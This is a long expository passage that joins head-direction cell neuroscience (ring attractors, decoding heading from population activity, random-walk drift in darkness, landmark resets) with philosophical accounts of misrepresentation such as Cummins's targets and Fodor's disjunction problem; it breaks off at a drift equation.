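# Head-direction drift in darkness and ring activity during sleep as tests of misrepresentation

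## The head-direction system and what it takes to misrepresent

Head-direction cells are neurons that each fire most when an animal's head points in a particular direction. Biologists have found them in fruit flies, locusts, fish, bats, mice and rats. Together the cells work as an internal compass, and an observer can tell the animal's heading (the direction its head points relative to its surroundings) from their joint activity. The compass keeps running in darkness, though its reading slowly drifts from the true heading. In mammals it also keeps running during rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, while the head is still.

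Neuroscientists commonly say that head-direction cells represent heading. If they do, they should also be able to misrepresent it. In darkness and during sleep, the cells' activity can stop matching the animal's actual heading. Whether either mismatch counts as misrepresentation depends on what representing involves, which philosophers have debated since the 1980s. The same question arises for artificial neural networks, because researchers also label their internal states by what those states seem to represent.

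### Cells, bump and ring

Taube, Muller and Ranck (1990) gave the first full description of head-direction cells in *Head-direction cells recorded from the postsubiculum in freely moving rats. I*. They let rats roam a cylinder whose main landmark was a white card taped to the inside wall, and recorded single neurons in the postsubiculum, a region next to the hippocampus. A video system tracked the rat's heading from two coloured lights on its head. About a quarter of the neurons fired according to heading. One cell might fire fast when the head pointed north and nearly stop by the time the rat had turned east, while another peaked at south-west. In a review of the field, *Investigating neural representations*, the philosopher of science William Bechtel (2014) adds that only direction in the horizontal plane matters to the firing, that the animal's ongoing behaviour hardly affects it, and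 that the pattern stays stable in a given environment for several days.

If we draw a hundred such cells in a circle, each at the angle of its preferred direction, the cells around one point are active at any moment and the rest are nearly quiet. This patch of activity is called the bump, and its centre marks one direction. When the head turns 30 degrees to the left, the bump moves 30 degrees round the circle, and a full turn brings it back to where it started.

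"Ring" here means a closed loop in the cells' activity. The firing rates of a hundred cells define one point in a hundred-dimensional space, and that point traces the loop as the head turns through 360 degrees. The circle on paper is only a drawing aid. In the rat, as Bechtel notes, the tissue contains no map of directions, so neighbouring cells need not prefer neighbouring angles. Anatomy does sometimes match the loop. The fruit fly has three anatomically separate rings of neurons, but *A multi-ring shifter network computes head direction in zebrafish* (Mei, Lavian and colleagues, 2026) reports three functional rings intermingled in the same part of the hindbrain, distinguishable only by how their cells respond to turning.

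### Why the bump stays and what moves it

If the cells merely relayed what the eyes see, the bump would vanish when the lights went out. The leading explanation of why it doesn't is the ring attractor, a recurrent network whose connections hold activity on the ring even without sensory input. Each cell excites cells with similar preferred directions and inhibits cells with distant ones. Suppose the bump sits at north. The north-preferring cells excite one another enough to go on firing, and their long-range inhibition keeps the south-preferring cells quiet, so the bump neither dies out nor spreads, and no second bump starts elsewhere. Chen, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*, give the standard equation:

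τ ∂u(x,t)/∂t = −u(x,t) + ∫ w(x,x′) F(u(x′,t)) dx′

Here u(x,t) is the activity at time t of the cells whose preferred direction is x, w(x,x′) is the connection strength from cells at x′ to cells at x, F converts activity into a firing rate, and τ sets how quickly activity changes. The term −u makes activity decay, and the integral adds the input from the rest of the population. A bump holds its shape when the two balance. If w depends only on the angle between x and x′, then rotating a balanced bump by any amount gives another balanced bump. The network therefore has a continuous family of steady states, one for every direction, and none is more stable than the others.

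A restoring force returns the bump to its shape if a disturbance deforms it, but because of that symmetry, no such force returns it to its earlier angle if it is pushed along the ring. The network can therefore hold the last heading for as long as it runs, but it is an unreliable memory because it also holds any displacement caused by noise, which is one source of drift in darkness.

Turning signals move the bump. They come from the balance organs of the inner ear, the flow of the visual scene and copies of motor commands. In one class of model, two extra sets of "shifter" cells receive these signals. One set grows more active in clockwise turns and the other in counterclockwise turns, and because their connections are skewed around the ring, any imbalance between them moves the bump. A rival class has no shifter cells, and turning speed instead alters the connections within a single ring.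 Mei and colleagues favour the shifter model for both flies and zebrafish. In imaging data from 27 fish, they found balanced numbers of cells preferring each direction of turn, which the single-ring model does not predict. They also proved that accurate tracking requires only that the difference in activity between the two sets of shifter cells be proportional to turning speed. In both classes of model, the bump's angle is effectively the starting angle plus all the turns since, so an error in any turn stays in the total.

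Landmarks correct the total. In *Head-direction cells recorded from the postsubiculum in freely moving rats. II*, Taube, Muller and Ranck (1990) moved the white card round the cylinder wall, and the cells' preferred directions turned with it by nearly the same angle. Bechtel cites experiments in which removing the visual cues often made the preferred directions of head-direction cells rotate unpredictably relative to the room. The firing locations of place cells (hippocampal neurons that fire at particular locations) rotated with them, so the cells stayed aligned with one another.

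### Vehicle, content and target

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, content and target, which the phrase "the bump represents north" does not separate. The vehicle is the physical state that does the representing, here the population activity with its bump at a certain angle. The content is what that state represents as being so, for instance that the head points north, and it can be true or false. The target is what the content is applied to on a given occasion, presumably the animal's present heading. A state misrepresents when its content is applied to a target and is false of that target.

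The notion of a target comes from the philosopher Robert Cummins, whose *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996) explains it with a chess program that has a variable named CURRENT_POSITION. Whatever board description the program stores there, its other routines treat as the current position. If the description puts the king on the wrong square, the program has made an error. The same description might be correct in a look-ahead routine that works out the position three moves later. So only the application of a description to a target can be correct or in error. On Cummins's account, the target depends on the state of the world and the function of the mechanism that produced the description, and the content has to depend on something else. If either determined the other, the two could never differ, and error would be impossible.

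So representing something unreal need not be an error. A chess program examining a line of play represents positions that may never occur on the board, and it represents them correctly if those moves would lead to them. A true statement can also be an error. Cummins imagines a student who answers an exam question with a true statement about how people recognise letters, when the question called for a different one.

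In *More about Error*, another chapter of the same book, Cummins distinguishes the size of an error from its seriousness, and cites annual deaths from mushroom poisoning as proof that a very small error can be very serious. A heading signal that is 20 degrees off might not matter to a rat crossing an open floor but might matter a great deal to one running for a small hole. The chapter also separates forced errors, in which the representational scheme contains no correct option, from unforced ones. The ring has a state for every horizontal heading, so a bump in the wrong place, if it is an error at all, is an unforced one. The animal doesn't have to notice the error, either. *Getting it Wrong*, a 2025 paper on mistakes across biology, argues that making a mistake requires no self-consciousness and extends the notion to single-celled organisms.

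### A wrong angle is not yet a misrepresentation

If an experimenter finds the bump 60 degrees away from the true heading, it may be misrepresenting the heading. Similarly, a ship's navigator using dead reckoning out of sight of land can mark the ship's position miles from where it is, even though the instruments are working properly.

A broken mechanism can produce the same observation, for example when damage to the inner ear distorts the turning signals. But a state produced by a broken mechanism can still be true, just as a fuel gauge stuck at half is accurate whenever the tank is half full. If the damage eliminates the bump, there is no reading that could be true or false.

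Or the activity may have no content. A simulation of the equation above, with some noise added, produces a bump that wanders around the ring. The bump is at a definite angle at each moment, but that angle is not a mistaken heading, because the simulation has no head whose direction it could misrepresent. This kind of activity results from wiring and noise alone, and philosophers would call it content-free.

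A decoder, the procedure that estimates an angle from recorded activity, will return an angle in all of these situations, so telling them apart requires evidence about the activity's function and which downstream circuits use it.

### The disjunction problem

The simplest account of where content comes from, that a state means whatever causes it, cannot explain how a state could be wrong. On this account, the firing of certain cells means north because they fire when the head points north. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argues in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984) that if a state's truth condition is whatever causes it, the condition is met whenever the state occurs, so the state is always true. Replacing causes with correlations doesn't help, in Fodor's view, because a correlation can be weak or strong but there is no such thing as a "miscorrelation".

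The usual illustration, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, is a mental state that dogs normally cause and that a fox causes one evening in poor light. We would like to say that the state means *dog* and that the fox caused an error. But foxes are among the state's causes, so a causal theory has just as much reason to say that it means *dog or fox*, which would make it true. This is the disjunction problem, which Fodor was still working on in his 1990 book *A Theory of Content and Other Essays*.

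The disjunction problem applies directly to the head-direction system. In the light, a bump at north occurs when the head points north. After some minutes in the dark, the same bump may occur when the head points north-east. If its causes fix its content, the content is *north, or north-east after some minutes in the dark*, and the drifted bump is true. A longer disjunction would make the bump true however far it drifted. Cummins remarked in *Covariance II*, a chapter of an earlier book (1989), that any reason a simple causal theorist has for calling a state a misrepresentation is a better reason for thinking that its content has been misdescribed.

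Measures of information have the same problem. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare a person wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image with a person seeing normally. The wearer reaches left for things on the right, yet both people's internal states carry the same amount of information about where things are. Likewise, a bump with a constant error of 40 degrees carries as much information about heading as a bump with no error, since anyone who knew the error could subtract it.

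One could accept the result and say that the bump is never wrong, but it would then be hard to say that the bump means anything. Egan's *How to think about mental content* quotes a 1988 passage in which Fred Dretske argued that only a system that can get things wrong has anything close to meaning when it gets them right.

Dretske's own remedy, in his 1986 chapter "Misrepresentation", was to appeal to function. One of the chapter's examples, as summarised by Feser (2010), is a faulty doorbell. When a short circuit rings the bell, the ringing doesn't indicate a visitor, but the bell still has the function of indicating one. In this functional sense, the ringing means, falsely, that someone is at the door. By the same reasoning, a bump at north means that the head points north if the bump's function is to indicate heading and it does this partly by being at north when the head points north.

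This allows for error but leaves open what the function is, a problem Dretske himself raised using marine bacteria. Some of these bacteria carry tiny magnets that, in the northern hemisphere, steer them down and away from oxygen-rich surface water, which is deadly to them. A bacterium moved to the southern hemisphere swims up and dies. Its magnet has misrepresented if its function is to indicate oxygen-poor water, but not if its function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field. Likewise, the function of the head-direction system could be to indicate *heading* or *the sum of the turning signals since the last landmark*. On the second reading, a bump that drifted because those signals were inaccurate has not misrepresented anything.

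Other remedies appeal to normal conditions or to dependencies among causal laws, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreement on any of them. Some philosophers think the difficulty is overrated. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, point out that if content requires only a positive correlation, a state can occur when its content is false, just as dark clouds can pass without rain. This makes error possible but doesn't by itself explain why the content is *dog* and not *dog or fox*. They appeal to natural selection to explain that.

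The problem also arises when a state has an unusual cause but is not a mistake. Manfredi and Summerfield (1992), in *Robustness without asymmetry*, credit Fodor's 1990 work with this observation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" can make someone think of a dog when no dog is present, without giving them a false belief.

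### Darkness and sleep as test cases

In darkness the animal can't see landmarks, but the turning signals continue. The bump persists and still moves when the head turns, but its angle drifts from the true heading. This looks like the navigator's case, because the mechanism is intact and its target still seems to be the head's current direction, as it was in the light. The drift might still not be misrepresentation, since the bump might represent something other than heading, or nothing downstream might use it.

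REM sleep is a harder case. A sleeping animal still has a heading, because its head points somewhere and an overhead camera can measure where. People often say, mistakenly, that it has no heading and that the ring therefore has nothing to be right or wrong about. The ring does stop tracking the heading, since the bump travels round it while the head stays put. But an experimenter can still get a definite number by subtracting the true heading from the virtual heading, which is the angle that a decoder fitted to waking activity gives for the sleeping activity.

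Whether that number measures an error depends on the target. If the sleeping ring's state is still applied to the present heading, the state is usually false, often by a wide margin. If the activity's function is to replay an earlier journey, its target is a past heading, and the head's present position is irrelevant, as the current board is to a chess program looking three moves ahead. If the activity has no function, the virtual heading has no more content than the angle of the bump on the laptop.

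## Reading a heading from neural activity and measuring its error

To find that the bump is 60 degrees off, an experimenter compares the animal's heading, measured with a camera, with the heading decoded from its neural activity. The decoder needs calibrating because spikes alone don't show which direction they correspond to. Experimenters therefore fit it in the light, with a stable landmark in view, when they have good reason to think that the bump and the actual heading agree.

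### From spikes to an angle

The first step is to record many cells at once. Ajabi, Keinath and colleagues (2023), in *Population dynamics of head-direction neurons during drift and reorientation*, placed mice on a circular platform 20 centimetres across, surrounded by an LED screen and covered by an opaque dome. The only landmark was a white vertical stripe on the screen. A miniature microscope on the mouse's head filmed neurons in the anterodorsal nucleus of the thalamus, a region dense with head-direction cells. The neurons glowed when they fired, and the microscope captured up to 255 of them at a time. Only three of the twelve mice that had the surgery provided enough cells to use. An overhead camera tracked the heading 30 times a second from a red light and a green light on either side of the microscope.

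The next step is to fit a tuning curve for each cell, which gives its average firing rate at each heading:

fᵢ(θ) = (spikes from cell i while the head pointed near θ) / (time the head spent pointing near θ)

Dividing by time matters because animals don't face all directions equally often. Without this division, a mouse that spent half the session facing the stripe would seem to have an excess of stripe-preferring cells.

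Decoding runs the tuning curves backwards. Given the spikes in a short time window, the decoder looks for the heading at which those spikes would have been most probable. The usual assumptions are that each cell's spike count follows a Poisson distribution (the standard model for random events with a known average rate) and that the cells vary independently of one another once the heading is fixed. The probability of counts n₁ to n_N in a window of length Δt is then

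P(n₁, …, n_N | θ) = ∏ᵢ [fᵢ(θ)Δt]^nᵢ · e^(−fᵢ(θ)Δt) / nᵢ!

Taking logarithms and dropping the terms that don't depend on θ gives the maximum-likelihood estimate:

θ̂ = the θ that maximises Σᵢ [nᵢ ln fᵢ(θ) − fᵢ(θ)Δt]

The first term favours headings at which the active cells usually fire, and the second penalises headings at which the cells should have fired more spikes overall.

Suppose four cells prefer north (0°), east (90°), south (180°) and west (270°). Each has the tuning curve fᵢ(θ) = 5e^cos(θ − φᵢ) spikes per second, where φᵢ is its preferred direction, so it fires at about 13.6 spikes per second when the heading is in that direction, 5 at right angles to it and 1.8 in the opposite direction. In one second the cells fire 12, 8, 2 and 2 spikes. The sum in the formula is 23.2 for a heading of 0°, 25.0 for 30°, 23.6 for 60° and 1.7 for 210°. A search in one-degree steps finds the maximum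 at 33°. Because these are natural logarithms, the difference between 25.0 and 1.7 means the counts are over ten billion times more probable at 30° than at 210°.

A simpler decoder, the population vector, represents each cell as an arrow pointing in its preferred direction, with a length proportional to its firing, and adds the arrows. Here the northward total is 12 − 2 = 10 and the eastward total is 8 − 2 = 6, giving a heading of 31° east of north. The fly study *Octopamine instructs head direction plasticity* used this method with wedges of a ring-shaped brain structure in place of single cells.

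The choice of decoder often matters less than the number of cells. In *A Comparison of Neural Decoding Methods and Population Coding*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested twelve decoders on 27 recordings from five brain regions in rats. The population vector and a closely related method had the largest errors. The other ten decoders, from classical regression to recurrent neural networks, did not differ significantly from one another. The best had an average error of 34°, but each recording contained only three to nine head-direction cells. For eleven of the twelve decoders, the error fell as the number of cells rose. Ajabi and colleagues, who typically had more than a hundred cells, reported a median error of 5.96° in the light. In their decoder, they replaced the Poisson distribution with one better suited to activity inferred from fluorescence.

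Decoding accuracy also varied by brain region and was highest in the anterior thalamus, even when Xu and colleagues used only small groups of cells from each recording. A larger error in a cortical recording is therefore not evidence that the animal's internal compass was further off that day.

A decoder should first pass a test on data left out of the fit. Bassett, Wills and Cacucci (2018), in *Self-Organized Attractor Dynamics in the Developing Head Direction Circuit*, used the odd minutes of a recording to decode the even minutes, and then the reverse. Once the decoder passes, the experimenter applies it unchanged in darkness. Refitting it there would hide the error the experiment is meant to measure. If the bump sat a constant 40° from its usual place, every refitted tuning curve would also turn by 40°, and the decoded heading would show no error.

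### The offset

The error at each moment is the offset, the decoded heading minus the measured heading. Since 359° and 1° are only two degrees apart, the difference has to be wrapped into the range from −180° to 180°:

offset(t) = wrap[θ_decoded(t) − θ_measured(t)], where wrap(x) = ((x + 180°) mod 360°) − 180°

If the four cells decode to 33° while the camera measures 350°, the raw difference is −317°, which wraps to an offset of +43°, so the bump is 43° clockwise of the head. Ajabi and colleagues subtract in the other order, so their signs are reversed.

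Wrapping the offset understates any slip of more than half a turn. A bump that has slipped 190° clockwise gets an offset of −170°, and one that has slipped a full turn gets zero. To measure drift, which is the change in the offset over time, experimenters undo the wrapping by assuming that the offset never jumps more than half a turn between successive frames. Ajabi and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the offset in each sliding window of about two-thirds of a second, and took its slope as the drift speed.

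The sign of the error is also worth keeping, because the median absolute error is the same for a bump that always sits 20° clockwise of the head and one that jumps between 20° clockwise and 20° counterclockwise. The first is a steady error in one direction, but the second could be just decoder noise.

The offset measures how far the bump has moved from the relation it had to the room during the lit baseline, when the decoder was fitted. If the experimenter had secretly moved the landmark before the baseline recording, and the bump had followed it, the decoder would have been fitted to the rotated arrangement, and the bump would be rotated even at zero offset. Counting an offset as an error therefore assumes that the animal was correctly oriented at baseline.

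### Finding the ring without measuring heading

A 2019 method called SPUD (spline parameterization for unsupervised decoding) works from the spikes alone. This avoids the concern that a decoder could find a heading in the activity only because the experimenter supplied headings to fit it. Its developers applied SPUD to recordings from the anterodorsal nucleus of seven mice foraging in an open space.

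In the space of firing rates described earlier, a whole recording forms a cloud of points. SPUD finds the cloud's shape with a technique called persistent homology, which places a ball around every point, grows all the balls at the same rate, and links two points when their balls touch. The links form loops, which fill in as the balls keep growing. Loops around chance gaps in the data fill in almost at once, while a loop around a real hole in the middle of the cloud stays open over a wide range of ball sizes. In one mouse, a single loop appeared at a radius of about 16 and lasted until about 43 (in units of the square root of the firing rate), with no sign of a more complicated shape such as a torus.

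Once SPUD has found a ring, it fits a closed curve of straight segments, usually twelve, through the cloud of points. It moves the corners until the curve passes close to the points without being needlessly long. It then measures distance along the curve, scaling the full length to 360°. To decode a moment of activity, it finds the nearest point on the curve and reads off that point's position.

These positions closely matched the mice's headings, which they would not have done if the curve had been stretched in some places and squeezed in others. Equal turns of the head therefore move the activity by roughly equal distances along the ring. A circuit that adds up turns would need this property, because the same turning signal has to produce the same change in angle wherever the bump starts.

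However, the match depends on which point on the curve is set to zero and which direction counts as increasing, and the spikes determine neither. Suppose the position along the curve goes from 10° to 40° to 70°. The head might have turned clockwise from 100° to 160°, or counterclockwise from 100° to 40°. After the decoding was complete, SPUD's developers chose the zero point and direction that best fitted the measured headings. Without that step, experimenters can read a position on the ring but cannot calculate its error. Repeating the step in darkness would erase any constant error, for the same reason that refitting an ordinary decoder would.

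Rubin, Sheintuch and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements*, used a different technique, also found a ring, and faced the same two choices. They decoded one mouse's heading from the relation between activity and heading in another mouse, and decoded waking headings with tuning curves taken only from REM sleep. This supports the idea that the ring belongs to the circuit and is not an artefact of one algorithm. But both teams used recordings from the same earlier experiment, so their agreement is not a replication in new animals.

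SPUD's position explained the cells' firing better than the measured heading did. In one session, accounting for the measured heading left 25% of the shared variation between cells unexplained, while accounting for SPUD's position left only 6%. The advantage in predicting individual cells was statistically clear in two of the three mice tested, but could have been chance in the third, which had ten recorded cells. SPUD's developers suggest that the mice may have been representing an inaccurate, past or future heading, or that the camera measurements contained errors. Part of the advantage may also arise because SPUD's position at each moment is calculated from the same spikes it is used to explain. The result fits the idea that the cells follow a shared internal angle that can differ from the heading even in the light, but it does not establish that this angle misrepresents anything.

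### What can look like drift

A growing offset can have causes other than a moving bump.

**Tracking errors.** The error may be in the measured heading. In some of Xu and colleagues' recordings, the two lights on the head were about 8 centimetres apart, so locating one of them a centimetre too far to the side would change the measured heading by about 7°. If the lights slip on the head, the offset jumps and keeps its new value after the room lights come back on, whereas a displaced bump usually realigns with the landmark. The video should also show the slip.

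**Anticipatory firing.** Head-direction cells in the thalamus fire slightly early, as though the head were already where it will be a moment later. *Thalamus and claustrum control parallel layer 1 circuits in retrosplenial cortex* gives the relation as

θ_A(t) = θ_T(t) + A · dθ_T/dt

where θ_T is the true heading, A is the lead time and θ_A is the heading that the cell's firing matches. With a lead of, say, 25 milliseconds and a turn of 200° per second, the offset would be 5°. It changes sign when the animal turns the other way and disappears when the head is still, so the check is to look at the offset while the head is still, or to estimate A in the light and subtract its effect. Averaging can create a similar mismatch in time. Bassett and colleagues decoded in one-second windows, so they averaged the measured heading over the same windows before comparing turning speeds.

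Decoder noise scatters the decoded angle when there are few cells or few spikes, even if the bump hasn't moved. The scatter on held-out data recorded in the light, with the same cells and window length, gives a baseline. Averaging over a longer window reduces both this scatter and the rapid left-right sweeps that some head-direction signals make in step with the theta rhythm, but it doesn't remove slow drift.

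**Changed tuning.** The cells might have changed the directions they prefer, which would make the frozen decoder out of date. This is the most serious alternative because it would undermine the decoder's reading. One can test for it by checking whether the cells' preferred directions have all shifted by the same angle. If the four cells from the earlier example now seem to prefer 40°, 130°, 220° and 310°, each has shifted by 40° and their spacing is intact, as one would expect if the bump had moved and the cells' tuning relative to it had stayed the same. If they instead seem to prefer 90°, 80°, 240° and 290°, the average shift is still 40°, but their spacing has changed and the frozen decoder's angle is no longer meaningful.

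The test is harder when the bump keeps drifting, since no cell then has one preferred direction for the whole session. Bassett and colleagues faced this problem in rat pups aged 13 to 14 days, whose eyes had not yet opened. The pups' cells had stable preferred directions in a box 20 centimetres wide, but many of the same cells seemed to lose their tuning in a box about 62 centimetres wide. For each spike from one cell, the researchers measured how far the head had turned whenever a second cell fired in the next ten seconds. The bump has little time to drift in ten seconds, so this reveals the angle between the two cells' preferred directions even if neither direction stays fixed in the room.

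The angles between cells in the large box matched those in the small one, even though the analysis included only cells with no significant tuning in the large box. When Bassett and colleagues decoded the large-box activity with tuning curves from the small box, the decoded direction moved as smoothly as it did in the small box. The cells were still working together as a compass, but the direction they jointly represented was no longer anchored to the room.

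Tuning also seems to last far longer than any session in darkness. The Transmitter's *Head direction cells stably orient mice to outside world*, a news report on research led by Adrien Peyrache, describes mice that explored a circular enclosure five days a week for four weeks. Cells in the postsubiculum kept their preferred directions and their relations to one another. When mice moved among four environments, single cells' preferred directions shifted more, but pairs of cells still kept their relative angles. This stability makes it less likely that cells routinely change their tuning within a few minutes of darkness. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, cautions that its methods left out cells that lost their response from one day to the next, which could make the population look more stable than it was.

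However, cells may not rotate together in every brain region. Xu and colleagues cite a mouse study in which head-direction cells in the medial entorhinal cortex and parasubiculum may have become uncoupled when experimenters changed the landmarks. So researchers need to repeat the test for each region and each experiment instead of relying on a result from the thalamus.

### Angles without a bump

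Even with all these checks, a decoder still returns an angle when there is no bump.

We can represent the population's state as a point in a plane, with coordinates (r cos θ, r sin θ). The angle θ is the decoded direction and the radius r is the strength of the bump. For θ = 60°, a state at radius 1 lies at (0.5, 0.866) and a state at radius 0.05 lies at (0.025, 0.043). The decoder returns 60° for both. If noise shifts each point left by 0.05, the strong state moves to (0.45, 0.866) and its decoded angle changes to 62.5°, an apparent error of 2.5°. The weak state moves to (−0.025, 0.043) and its decoded angle changes to 120°, an apparent error of 60°.

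The remedy is to report how strong the bump is and how closely the activity resembles a state on the ring. Ajabi and colleagues reconstruct the bump by averaging the cells' activity rᵢ at each direction, weighted by their tuning curves:

A(θ) = Σᵢ fᵢ(θ) rᵢ / Σᵢ fᵢ(θ)

The difference between the highest and lowest values of A(θ) is a simple measure of the bump's amplitude. They also estimate the network gain, the population's overall activity relative to baseline, as the factor by which the tuning curves have to be multiplied to fit the observed activity best:

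gain = Σᵢ rᵢ fᵢ(θ̂) / Σᵢ fᵢ(θ̂)²

They then divide the result by its average at baseline. Distance from the ring is the distance between the observed activity and the nearest state on the ring. In the four-cell example, we can approximate it by the distance between the observed spike counts and the counts expected at the decoded angle. The table gives these quantities for four possible seconds of activity. We don't divide the gain in the table because the tuning curves serve as the baseline.

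| Spikes (N, E, S, W) | Decoded angle | Network gain | Bump amplitude | Distance from ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 8, 2, 2 | 33° | 0.98 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 45° | 0.69 | 0 | 7.7 |
| 10, 2, 10, 2 | 45° | 0.69 | 1.7 | 11.1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 45° | 0 | 0 | 14.8 |

In the lower three rows, the spikes favour no single direction. The four diagonal directions tie for the maximum because the expected total of spikes is very slightly lower there, and a program that keeps the first maximum it finds returns 45°, even for complete silence. In the third row it returns north-east although the active cells prefer north and south. The gain alone would not reveal the problem, because it is reasonably high, at 0.69, for a population with no bump.

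With so few spikes, random variation alone often puts a genuine bump about 5 units from the ring, so a single distance of 7.7 would prove little. Experimenters can measure the range of distances and amplitudes in the held-out lit data and flag any reading outside that range. This check is especially important in sleep, when the activity can leave the waking ring.

Reporting the offset both with and without the flagged readings is safer than deleting them, because the bump may drift most when it is weak, and the remaining data would then understate the drift. An offset of 60° with a strong bump close to the ring could be a false heading. The same offset with no bump is not evidence of one, because the decoder outputs a heading whether or not there is a bump.

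## How the heading signal drifts in darkness

In darkness the offset grows because the bump's angle is a running total of sensed turns, which never quite match the real ones.

### How small errors add up

We can relate the sensed turning speed s to the head's actual turning speed ω:

s(t) = g ω(t) + b + η(t)

The integration gain g is how far the bump moves for each degree the head turns, and it would be exactly 1 in a perfect compass. (Despite the name, it is unrelated to network gain, the population's overall activity.) The bias b is a constant false turning signal, and η is noise that averages zero. Adding up the sensed turns and subtracting the real ones gives the offset δ:

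δ(t) = δ(0) + (g − 1)[H(t) − H(0)] + bt + ∫₀ᵗ η(t′) dt′

H is the heading without wrapping, so two full clockwise turns add 720°.

If g is 0.9, a full clockwise turn moves the bump only 324° and leaves it 36° behind. A full counterclockwise turn then removes the error, because this term depends on the net turn, not the total turning. A bias of half a degree per second adds 30° of error every minute, even if the head stays still.

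Noise is less predictable. Split the time t into short steps of length Δt, and suppose that each step adds an independent error with mean zero and variance σ². Because the errors are independent, their covariances are zero, and the variance of the total is just the sum of the separate variances:

variance = (t/Δt) σ² = Dt, where D = σ²/Δt

The offset follows a random walk, so its average stays at zero while the spread around it widens. Its variance after time t is Dt, where D is the diffusion coefficient, so the standard deviation doubles when the time quadruples. Many textbooks define D by variance = 2Dt instead, which would halve every value of D given below.

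Vafidis, Owald and colleagues (2022), in *Learning accurate path integration in ring attractor models*, estimated D for a simulated fly compass with 60 head-direction cells and 60 shifter cells. They first used a learning rule and visual input to tune the connections over about 22 hours of simulated time, then ran the network in darkness 1,000 times, for a minute each time, at turning speeds typical of a fly. D was 24.5 deg²/s, where the variance of the errors is Dt. After 60 seconds, the variance is therefore about 1,470 deg² and the standard deviation about 38°.

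A real fly's connections are unlikely to be so regular. When Vafidis and colleagues made the connections randomly uneven, D rose to an average of 82.3 deg²/s across 12 networks. The table shows how widely the errors would spread at both values of D if they follow a normal distribution. The last row also requires that they keep growing at the same rate beyond the simulated minute.

| Time in darkness | Regular network: standard deviation | Regular network: within 60° of heading | Uneven network: standard deviation | Uneven network: within 60° of heading |
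|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 16° | over 99% | 29° | 96% |
| 60 s | 38° | 88% | 70° | 61% |
| 240 s | 77° | 57% | 141° | 36% |

A bump at a random angle would be within 60° of the heading a third of the time, so after four minutes the uneven network's bump would indicate almost nothing about heading. The actual figures would probably be worse for uneven networks, because D leaves out average displacement and these bumps moved more easily in one direction than the other.

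In these runs, D reflects errors from imperfect integration rather than neural noise, because Vafidis and colleagues added no noise. For example, the bump hardly moved when the head turned more slowly than about 30° per second. The simulated fly turned at random, so the missed turns also added up at random. When the head was still, the bump stayed in place for the three minutes they tested.

Doubling the number of head-direction cells made the network sensitive to slow turns, but it also made it easier for noise to move the bump. With few cells, the ring has slight dips at the angles the cells prefer, and these hold the bump in place against both noise and slow turns. Vafidis and colleagues cite recordings in which the correlation between bump and heading in darkness ranged from 0.3 to 0.95 across flies, compared with nearly 1 in the simulation of the regular network.

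### Drift in rats and mice

Early recordings in rats fit this account. Mizumori and Williams (1993) found that head-direction cells keep their tuning for some time in complete darkness but gradually drift, especially if the rat moves around. We would expect this if most errors occur during turns. Goodridge and colleagues (1998) also found that preferred directions held steady in the dark for a while.

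In *Maintaining a Cognitive Map in Darkness*, Cheung, Ball and colleagues (2012) asked whether a random walk could account for the drift. Earlier studies had found that the drift was about equally likely to go in either direction and that its typical size didn't change from one two-minute session to the next. In one sample of 19 cells, the drift ranged from 5.1° to 26.6° per minute. Cheung and colleagues simulated 10,000 random walks, drew samples of 19 from them, and judged that these matched the recorded drift well enough for a first approximation. Nineteen cells are too few to rule out a modest bias or a weak pull towards some direction.

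Other estimates are much lower. Grieves, Shinder and colleagues (2022), in *The Neural Correlates of Spatial Disorientation in Head Direction Cells*, cite about 1.5° per minute. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in measurement time, because the average drift rate of a random walk falls as the measurement gets longer. With D at 24.5 deg²/s, the average size of the offset is about 31° after one minute and 61° after four, so the same bump would appear to drift at 31° per minute in the first case and 15° per minute in the second.

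*Coordinated head direction representations in mouse anterodorsal thalamic nucleus and retrosplenial cortex* reports that preferred directions in mice became more variable, and sometimes drifted continuously, after the landmark light went off. The drift in the thalamus was correlated with the drift in the retrosplenial cortex, another region that contains head-direction cells. This correlation suggests that the bump moved rather than that individual cells changed their tuning.

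### When a landmark disappears and returns elsewhere

Ajabi and colleagues found that real drift depends on its past, unlike a pure random walk, in which the next step doesn't depend on how the walk reached its present position. After a baseline period with the white stripe in view, they turned the stripe off for two minutes, then showed it again for two minutes, 90° from its last position. They repeated this four times in each session.

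When the stripe went off, network gain fell abruptly and drift increased. With the stripe on, the gain was about the same whichever way the bump pointed. In darkness, it stayed close to normal when the bump pointed to where the stripe should have been, but fell much further when the bump pointed the other way. Ajabi and colleagues call this a memory trace of the stripe. They suggest that it steadies the bump, because noise moves a strong bump less easily than a weak one, but they leave open whether it helps guide the animal.

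When the stripe reappeared, the bump typically rotated to realign with it, which Ajabi and colleagues call a reset. The bump passed through all the angles in between, and no second bump appeared at the destination. The speed varied widely. The researchers classed 22 of the roughly 90° resets as fast and 20 as slow, and some took more than 30 seconds. Both groups had similar network gain just before the stripe returned, but five seconds later the gain was lower in the fast group.

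Lower gain might speed up resets because the loop of activity states shrinks when overall activity falls, so the bump has less distance to cover to reach a new angle. A ring-attractor model that included network gain distinguished fast resets from slow ones with 71% accuracy, whereas labelling every reset "fast" would have been right 52% of the time. But the researchers didn't manipulate the gain directly, so the drop in gain may accompany fast resets without causing them. The mice also tended to turn their heads more slowly just before fast resets.

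The direction of the drift depended on what the mouse had seen earlier. In the first dark period, the offset wandered around its baseline value with no preferred direction, much like a random walk. By the second, the stripe had moved the bump 90° from its baseline alignment, and the bump tended to drift back. By the third and fourth, the stripe had moved it about 180° and then 270°, and the bump tended to drift further in the direction of the shifts. This also took it towards its baseline alignment, because a bump moved 270° is only 90° short of a full turn.

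So drift sometimes reduces the offset. If we take the baseline alignment as correct, the bump in these later dark periods moved, on average, towards the true heading with no visible landmark.

The simplest way to add such a pull to the random walk is

dδ/dt = −kδ + η(t)

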